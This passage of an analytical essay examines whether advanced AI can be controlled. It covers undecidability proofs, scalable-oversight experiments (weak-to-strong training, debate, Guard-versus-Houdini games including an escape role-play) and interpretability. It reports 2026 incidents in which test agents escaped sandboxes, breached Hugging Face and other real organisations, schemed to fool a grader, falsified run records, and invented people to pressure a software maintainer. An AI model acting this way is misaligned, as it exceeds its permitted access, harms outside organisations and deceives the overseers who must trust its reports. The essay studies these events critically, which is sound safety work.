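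I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. A system that starts without power needs time and opportunities to get it, and people may notice in the meantime. But their argument doesn't show that people will withhold access when granting it is profitable. They also argue that people equipped with AI tools can keep up. That holds only if the tools are reliable when people use them to check a stronger system, and researchers can test whether they are.

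### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their proof rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can always correctly tell, for every other program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

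Suppose that somebody had a perfect harm checker, Harm(R, D). It takes a program R and the data D that R receives from the world, always finishes, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE if it wouldn't. Now pick any program T with any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world. If T ever finishes, HaltHarm then does something harmful. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops:

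Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T stops on input I.

The harm checker would let us find out whether program T stops on input I, for every possible T and I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the harm checker can't exist.

To extend this argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. They also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. It follows that no single algorithm can contain such a machine in every case.

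The mathematics is sound, but it proves less than the title "Superintelligence cannot be contained" suggests. Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at the University of Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But engineers want to know about a particular program, and some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

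An example that Alfonseca and colleagues chose to show the difficulty now illustrates CSER's point. A busy beaver is a very small program that does as much as any program of its size can do before stopping. In 2021 they reported that nobody had settled the case of programs with five internal states. The best known candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody could prove that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that the candidate was the busy beaver. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved this particular case by working hard on it. Some programs can resist analysis even when they are tiny, however. Whether at least one six-state program stops seems to depend on an unsolved problem in number theory, so people may not be able to settle that case.

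The argument has another gap, which seems to me more important. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is never wrong, but it doesn't rule out a guard that can answer "don't know" and blocks whatever it can't clear. Such a guard's only mistakes would be blocking harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions exist, though at best with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, and the proof doesn't require those errors to include missed harms. But this caution makes the system less useful, and a guard that blocks everything is perfectly safe but makes the system useless. How much useful work a cautious guard could clear depends on engineering and on someone writing down a definition of harm, which the proof assumes we already have.

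Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, ask how this applies to neural networks. A single pass through a network always stops, because it consists of a fixed number of simple operations. If the input is L bits long, one could in principle try all 2^L inputs and inspect every output, so the question is decidable. This is impractical even for a thousand bits, roughly the length of one long sentence, because 2^1000 has 302 digits. When developers run the network in a loop, as they do with an agent, it is no longer guaranteed to stop unless they limit the number of steps. Melo and colleagues also address the objection that Turing's theorem strictly doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. They answer that checking one computer exhaustively would take a much bigger computer, and checking that one would take a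 bigger one still. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts they have already proved safe, though this method has its own difficulties.

Their conclusion also shows a weakness in CSER's reply. Particular programs are easiest to predict when engineers wrote them so that others could check them, and nobody wrote the rules inside a large neural network. CSER suggests building AI systems that don't run arbitrary subroutines, but today's agents constantly write and run new programs. CSER says plainly that it is refuting only the claim of impossibility in principle, and that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice.

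Of two more recent papers, one extends the formal argument and the other disputes it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any formal system rich enough to reason about a general-purpose computer contains arithmetic, so it leaves some true statements without a proof, including some that say a machine is safe. This goes a little further than the halting argument, because Gödel's theorem concerns individual statements. But the statement that a particular machine is safe may not be one of those without a proof. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes that Rice's theorem can be used the way Alfonseca and colleagues use it. One difficulty is that Rice's theorem covers what a program outputs for a given input, but whether an output hurts anybody also depends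 on the world.

Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca, discussing machines as intelligent as people, applied his own standard to humans by asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. Clearly it isn't, but armies, schools and prisons function without that degree of control.

### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

Yampolskiy's argument is broader. Researchers who try to control advanced AI assume that they can succeed, but he found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that they can. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks we will have to face it eventually and will get only one attempt. He argues that partial safety is no safety when humanity's existence is at stake, and he concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100% safe. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*,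 the notice that announced his later book, reports his conclusion that nobody should develop the technology without such a proof.

Part of his case isn't mathematical. If people stay in charge, they may give foolish, contradictory or malicious orders, and the system will carry them out. If the system decides for them, like the car that drives to the gym, they may be safe but they aren't in control. So, he says, no arrangement offers both control and safety. This seems to define control too strictly. A driver can steer a car into a wall, but we don't usually conclude that cars are uncontrollable. His own scheme also includes two intermediate kinds of control, in which the system interprets an order sensibly and the person can still give another one.

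He also reproduces a short proof that the "global" control problem, keeping every advanced AI system everywhere under control, has no solution. Even if somebody builds a system and proves it safe, somebody else can strip the safeguards from a copy, or independently build a system without any, and distribute it so widely that nobody can recall it. The proof is weak because it shows only that this could happen and doesn't address whether laws or limits on computing power could prevent it. But the problem is real, and it doesn't depend on the machine being more intelligent than its owner.

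Yampolskiy's argument depends mostly on the demand for 100% safety. Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, point out that American regulators want the frequency of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. Yampolskiy could answer that a reactor accident leaves survivors who can learn from it, while extinction leaves none. That justifies a much lower limit, but not treating any risk above zero as failure, because no alternative, including never building superintelligence, guarantees human survival either.

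The burden of proof is also less one-sided than Yampolskiy makes it out to be. He quotes Paul Christiano, who noted that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so early failures don't tell us much. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is himself very pessimistic. Yudkowsky pointed out that calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so one counterexample would refute it.

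The reply most relevant to premise 2, among those Yampolskiy gathers, comes from the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. They accept that people might find it nearly impossible to control a much more intelligent system that is trying to escape. But people design the system, so they have a chance to decide what it tries to do in the first place, whereas tigers and employees come with goals of their own. If a weaker party could reliably instil goals in a stronger one, the struggle for control that premise 2 describes would not arise. Whether a weaker party can do that is partly an empirical question.

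### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Nobody can yet test how humans would supervise a superintelligence. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a small AI model in place of the human and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence. Their work is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let weaker overseers, human or AI, supervise a stronger AI system.

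The experiment has three steps. The researchers train the small model on a task for which they have the correct answers. They then let it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, which shows how well it could do with a perfect teacher. If the student merely imitated its weak teacher, it would end up no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues measured its progress by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

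PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, and the large model gets 90% when trained by a perfect teacher but 75% when trained by the weak supervisor. Then PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, which means the large model has recovered half the gap. A PGR of 0 would mean it did no better than its weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 would mean it did as well as it would have with a perfect teacher.

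When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Changing the training to let GPT-4 stick to its own answer when it was confident raised the figure to nearly 80%. The method did much worse at predicting which of two answers people will prefer, a task closer to how companies train chatbots.

The large model could outperform its teacher, even though the labels it learned from contained the teacher's mistakes, because it had already picked up most of the relevant ability from the text it trained on. The labels mainly told it which task to perform. If the teacher's mistakes are random, the rule that best fits the labels is still the correct one. But if the mistakes are systematic, as when a teacher always falls for the same fallacy, the rule "say what the teacher would believe" fits the labels perfectly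 well too. Burns and colleagues recognised this danger, and thought that future models might be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating GPT-2's.

These results are from 2023 and the models are now far out of date, but two limits of the method don't depend on the models. First, the student wasn't working against its teacher, so the experiment concerns teaching a system without contrary goals. Second, the researchers could calculate the PGR only because they had the correct answers. With a real superintelligence, people would have the teacher's 60 but wouldn't know whether the student had scored 75 or 50.

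### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed another method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two strong AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than telling one that survives a capable opponent, so that a judge could settle questions too hard to answer alone.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a story that only the debaters could read. Without help, AI judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After a debate, this rose to 76% and 88%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because one might fear that more capable systems would mislead them more. Zachary Kenton and colleagues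 at Google DeepMind then tested debate on a wider set of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate did better than a single AI adviser arguing for an answer that might be wrong. On tasks where the judge wasn't missing any information, such as mathematics and logic, debate often had no clear advantage over the judge answering alone.

That second result matters for premise 2. Khan's judges lacked a text, and an honest debater could supply the decisive quotation. A quotation would not be enough for people facing a superintelligence, because they would be unable to follow the argument. Engels and colleagues also mention that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

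### How oversight changes as the gap grows

The debate studies show that oversight can work across a particular gap in ability. Engels and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted to know what happens as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, a model that tries to defeat the oversight. They played every available Guard against every Houdini and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system chess players use. A Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H with probability

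p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, p = 1/2, so each side wins half the games. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and p = 1/(1 + 10), so the weaker side wins about 1 game in 11. If the Houdini is 800 points ahead, the weaker side wins 1 game in 101.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, not general ability. Engels and colleagues propose that the two are related in three phases. Below some minimum, a model can't play at all. Above that, its skill rises in a straight line with its general ability. Past a second threshold, more intelligence makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. They tested this on a simple counting game, and the models' skill did level off once the models had discovered the winning strategy. A control that resembles noughts and crosses stays effective however intelligent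 the other side becomes, so premise 2 can't be true of every control. It isn't known how many of the controls that people need are like that.

Engels and colleagues then ran four games meant to resemble real oversight:

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent by talking and voting.
- In Debate, a judge who hasn't seen the evidence decides between two debaters.
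- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a computer program and another inspects the program for flaws.
- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape in a role-play, a monitor tries to prevent it, and a third model narrates and decides the outcome.

In three of the four games, general ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. Villagers improved faster than their hidden opponents, and in Debate and Wargames only the overseers improved at all. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the Houdini more, but this was because more capable attackers produced a working flaw more often, not because they hid it better. These results are more encouraging than premise 2 would suggest, at least while both sides get more capable together.

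The figures for a large gap look much worse. Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success when the target is 400 points ahead in general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous models' answers. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's rate is higher mostly because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the target gets stronger.

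They also assume that people use the best available strategy, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, that model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, but the formula shows why adding steps can still help. Suppose a game favours the Guard by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. A target 800 points above the first Guard then wins 10 times out of 11, so direct oversight works 9% of the time. With one model in between, each contest is even, and the chance of winning both is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. With four steps, each succeeds about 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. With eight steps, the overall chance drops to 27% because more steps have to succeed. If the game favours neither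 side at equal ability, extra steps only lower the chance of success. Across a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step and 6% with two.

So the ladder works where overseers have a built-in advantage, and designers should look for such arrangements. But even in this favourable example the ladder fails two times out of three, and nobody would accept those odds for something that can be tried only once. Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people must pass the test repeatedly and a single failure is permanent. With one test a year and a 10% chance of failing each one, the chance that people are still in control falls to 50% after about six and a half years.

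These percentages are not forecasts about real systems, because the models were playing a part their prompts assigned and all of them date from early 2025 or before. The role-play in particular may measure storytelling more than strategy. In 12% of the Wargames transcripts, the narrator brought in the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, a stock character from a chatbot website. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that skill never levels off. The study's contribution is a method that others could apply to real monitoring systems.

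### Letting AI systems do the safety research

AI companies have taken the idea of a ladder seriously for some years. In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever set out a plan at OpenAI to build an AI system that would do alignment research, so that each generation could help make the next one safe. No model could do such work at the time, but some now can.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested whether AI research agents could fix known faults in AI models. The agents, built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tackled one fault at a time by giving a model further training. The faults included deception, flattering users instead of telling them the truth, and giving in to prompts designed to get round the safeguards. The agents reliably raised scores on several safety benchmarks, and the retrained models largely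 kept their general abilities. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best methods could outperform the human ones. Chen and colleagues also suggest that current agents might not need guidance from experienced researchers.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the humans submitted a single idea while the agents could improve their scores by trial and error. But an AI company would buy such agents precisely because they make trial and error cheap. A more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults for which people already had tests, so that a benchmark fixed in advance, rather than human opinion, determined whether a repair had worked. The hospital owner likewise didn't have to understand surgery, because he could judge the results by counting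 recoveries.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which one AI system works with human researchers to align its successor, and describes three ways it could fail. The system might sabotage the work. It might try honestly and find no solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Or it might honestly produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither the humans nor the AI systems notice, and people would then go ahead with a misaligned successor, believing it was safe. The paper argues that the third failure is likely because people find many of the research tasks hard to supervise, and because important parts of the research are fuzzy, meaning roughly that no test can settle whether the work is right.

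The two 2026 papers are compatible, since one studies tasks with a score and the other studies tasks without one. Together they suggest that a weaker party can direct a stronger one as long as it can recognise success, as the researchers could in the experiment with weak teachers because they had the correct answers. It is still unclear how often honest AI researchers would make errors that everyone misses. Somebody could find out by planting known mistakes in AI-written safety studies and counting how many the reviewers catch.

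## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about control?

The models in the oversight games were playing roles assigned by their prompts. In the summer of 2026, something similar happened by accident on real computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each found that AI agents they were testing had attacked outsiders without being told to. The tests all measured hacking ability, and the testers had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to see what the models could do without them.

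### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that the company had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

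OpenAI had asked the agents to do ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet and from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did there. It was written by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety research group.

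Many of the tasks were impossible to solve through the specified flaw. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them began leaving messages in an internal software store that all the sandboxes used, and other agents answered. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

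According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The attack was already fading because many of the agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped running at the same time the day before. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably shut them down. OpenAI can't have done it to end the attack, since nobody there knew about the attack yet.

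OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in late May one of the company's teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the software store in the same way, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day.

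When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July another alert went off, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's research network. They gained administrator access to a cluster of machines there. Investigators connected the two cases on 20 July, nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI then stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all use of the research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

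### Three breaches by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Each run gave Claude a fictional scenario and asked it to find a flag on another machine. The prompt said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment. So these models, unlike OpenAI's, didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

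In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and fifteen real systems ran it before the registry's security system removed it about an hour later. One of those systems was at a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. A third, unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

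None of these breaches was discovered when it happened, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its cyber tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the breaches.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The unreleased model worked out that it had broken into a real company and stopped on its own. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on.

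Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the test asked while believing something false. That explanation fits Mythos 5 fairly well but Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic says that models which kept going after recognising a real target did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its description of the incident mentions that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also notes that the newest model behaved best, but rightly adds that three isolated incidents aren't enough to establish a trend.

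### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this wasn't an escape either. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and shut down every run within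 an hour of the alert. They have found no resulting harm, but they say that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

Some of these agents concluded that the task had no permitted solution because their prompt was faulty. Others had the instructions they needed to solve it properly but still broke the rules. No one had instructed them either to deceive people or not to, and their deception included inventing people. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem.

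### What were the agents after?

Wijk and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to understand how they were being scored. A month earlier, the agents had seemed to be trying to steal the answers, when Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test.

The agents had found a way to calculate the flags within hours of setting up the message board. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a scorer would check the record of each run to see whether the agent had obtained its flag in the intended way. So they looked for ways to fool this scorer, and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. The scorer OpenAI used didn't check the records, so the agents could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

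The evidence for this motive comes from what the agents wrote to each other and in their private reasoning. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. When the investigators had each agent classified by its main motive, about 60% were classified as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records. The two accounts are therefore more similar than they seem, and OpenAI still calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident.

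These percentages are less certain than they look. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records, many of them around a million words long or more, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. The attackers had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records, though apparently only as small trials. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. Even complete and unaltered records wouldn't show how far an agent's written reasoning reflects the actual causes of its behavior.

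It is easier to establish that many agents recognised they were breaking the rules, because what they wrote can be compared with what they did next. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then went ahead because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. A scan of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. A few refused to take part. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but a fellow agent, apparently the same one that had found the stolen credentials, vetoed this as manipulation of a real person.

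The records also bear on Hinton's argument about subgoals. Of the 100 agents, 66 sought credentials or infrastructure for general use, which is the kind of resource-gathering Omohundro predicted. The evidence was weaker for his other prediction, that a system will try to stay in operation. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs so that others could learn from the result, and one coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. Still, they seem to have valued staying in operation only as long as it helped with the score.

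### Loss of control, or poor security?

None of these cases was a full loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct a system. Once the testers knew what was happening, they shut the agents down. But the limits on what the agents could reach didn't hold or didn't exist, and people found out late. Until then, they were like Wiener's factory owner, who had a working switch but didn't know he should use it.

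One reading is that these were ordinary security failures, which explains how the agents got as far as they did. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same credentials for a shared service and let testing continue after an alert, Anthropic and Irregular didn't check an internet connection, and AISI relied on general network monitoring that wasn't designed to watch agents. The remedies are familiar too. In a test it built after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure while doing ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its monitoring of agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if anyone had switched it on for these tests, though that claim is about the system it had in late August, after it had studied the incident.

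Poor security doesn't explain why the agents used the openings they found, since nobody had told them to. OpenAI attributes this behavior partly to training. Attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and training then rewarded them.

The other reading, that people were beginning to lose control, better accounts for agents that knowingly exceeded their instructions, took orders from each other and tampered with the records of what they had done. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". But the agents were only trying to pass a test, which counts against this reading. The investigators also found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, as opposed to fooling automatic checks, and in Anthropic's third case the model stopped without being told to.

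Both readings can be right, since one is about what the agents were able to do and the other is about what they tended to do. They differ mainly in what they predict. If poor security was the only cause, the incidents should largely stop once companies make their test environments more secure.

OpenAI's record since then isn't encouraging. In August it paused part of its training on models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August but restarted two days later, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in training got round the internet restrictions again and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, saying it would resume training only when it was confident in additional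 safeguards. By late November outsiders were testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that at least some of the work had resumed, though it doesn't show when, or whether the pause on training had completely ended.

### Were these systems smarter than people?

The AI systems in these incidents were smarter than humans in only some respects. The research model's agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and went from a single Hugging Face server to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Few human hackers could do that. But the same agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that wasn't checking. One of them asked its peers for objections to a risky plan, gave them about 40 seconds to reply and took their silence for consent. Claude's break-ins relied on basic methods, and the agent that invented many supporters failed to persuade a careful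 volunteer.

So the incidents don't test premise 2, which concerns systems more intelligent than the people who designed the controls. They show that controls can fail before AI reaches that level, against systems that are very good at one thing, work fast and come in large numbers. People regained control each time, but that isn't very reassuring. They succeeded partly because the agents made mistakes or happened to stop running, which a more capable system might not do.

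## Why do the builders of AI systems not understand them?

OpenAI had all the weights of the agents that attacked Hugging Face and long records of what they wrote, but the investigators still had to infer the agents' motives from those records. This difficulty comes from the way developers make these systems, not from carelessness by OpenAI.

An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. If a bank's software refuses a withdrawal, an engineer can find the line that compares the amount with the balance, ask a colleague why it is there, and change it. A language model's refusal of a request comes from a great many weights that each contribute a little, so there is no equivalent line for an engineer to find.

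Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and was among the first to study the insides of neural networks systematically, often describes such systems as "grown more than they are built". Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, explains the phrase by comparing training to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, waters it and puts up a trellis, which determines roughly where the plant will grow but not the shape of each branch. Developers choose the architecture (the arrangement of units and layers), the kind of data and the training algorithm, and the model's mechanisms emerge from these. The comparison understates how much developers can observe, because they can copy a network exactly, halt it at any step and read every number in it.

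Developers usually can't say why a particular prompt produced a particular answer, or what the model would do in conditions unlike those of its training and testing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model looks competent when tested on photographs of fishermen with their catch, and its score gives no indication that it may do badly with a fish in the sea.

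Another of their examples is a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The network learned a method based on waves, which amounts to turning each number into a position on a circle and combining the angles, rather than adding and then subtracting twelve as a person would. The researchers knew the task completely and could read all the weights, but they worked out this method only after the network had learned it.

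### Why reading the numbers does not help

Size is one obstacle to understanding the largest models. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years. But even the clock network, which was small, couldn't be understood just by reading its weights. A weight is only the strength of one unit's effect on another, and knowing it doesn't help unless we know what the two units respond to.

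In some parts of a network, the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could mix the numbers in such a part and adjust the following weights to undo the mixing. The model would behave identically with entirely different numbers inside.

Some of a network's units, usually called neurons, have a clear meaning, but many don't. In early image models, researchers found neurons that responded to curves, wheels or cars, and saw that the car neuron responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. When Olah, Amodei and their colleagues studied language models in 2021, they found some neurons of this kind, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Studying larger pieces of a network doesn't solve the problem, according to Sharkey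 and colleagues, because whole layers are too coarse to have one function and some concepts seem to be spread over several layers. They trace the idea that concepts need not correspond to single neurons back to a paper Hinton published in 1981.

### Five concepts in two numbers

Elhage and colleagues proposed that these neurons are jumbled because a network has more useful concepts to store than it has neurons, and so stores the concepts as overlapping patterns. They called this superposition and showed it in networks small enough to understand completely.

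One of these networks had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When most features were present most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five.

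The last case can be pictured as five arrows, one for each feature, pointing from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, 72 degrees apart. The two stored numbers are a point's horizontal and vertical position. To read a feature, the network measures how far the point lies in the direction of that feature's arrow. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, each feature's reading is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and A's. The features on either side of A therefore have readings of cos 72°, or about 0.31, although neither is present.

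| Feature | Direction | Reading with A alone | Reading with A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When A appears alone, the network can correct these errors. The rule that turns negative totals into zero removes the readings for C and D. An offset of −0.31 removes the false readings for B and E, but it also lowers the true reading for A to 0.69. Longer arrows can partly make up for this loss.

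When A and C are both present, the clean-up fails badly. B has the highest reading even though it is absent, and the same offset wipes out A and C. This happens with any two features that aren't neighbours on the pentagon.

Superposition therefore helps only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is present half the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together 81% of the time. That falls to 8% if each is present 10% of the time, and to about 0.1% if each is present 1% of the time. Most real concepts are rare. Very few words in a large body of text refer to Martin Luther King (an example from Elhage and colleagues), so a network loses little by letting that concept overlap with others.

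The same example shows why looking at a single neuron can mislead. Suppose one neuron holds the horizontal position, which is 1.00 for A, 0.31 for B or E, and −0.81 for C or D. A researcher who looks for the inputs that activate it most will label it the "A neuron". She will then mistake B at full strength for a faint trace of A, and nothing in the label indicates that the neuron also helps to store C and D.

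Real networks have far more than two dimensions, which reduces the interference between concepts but makes the network harder for researchers to understand. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons can hold far more concepts than neurons, with much less interference than 0.31. Amodei thinks that even a small commercial model may contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers have since found methods that separate some of the overlapping features.

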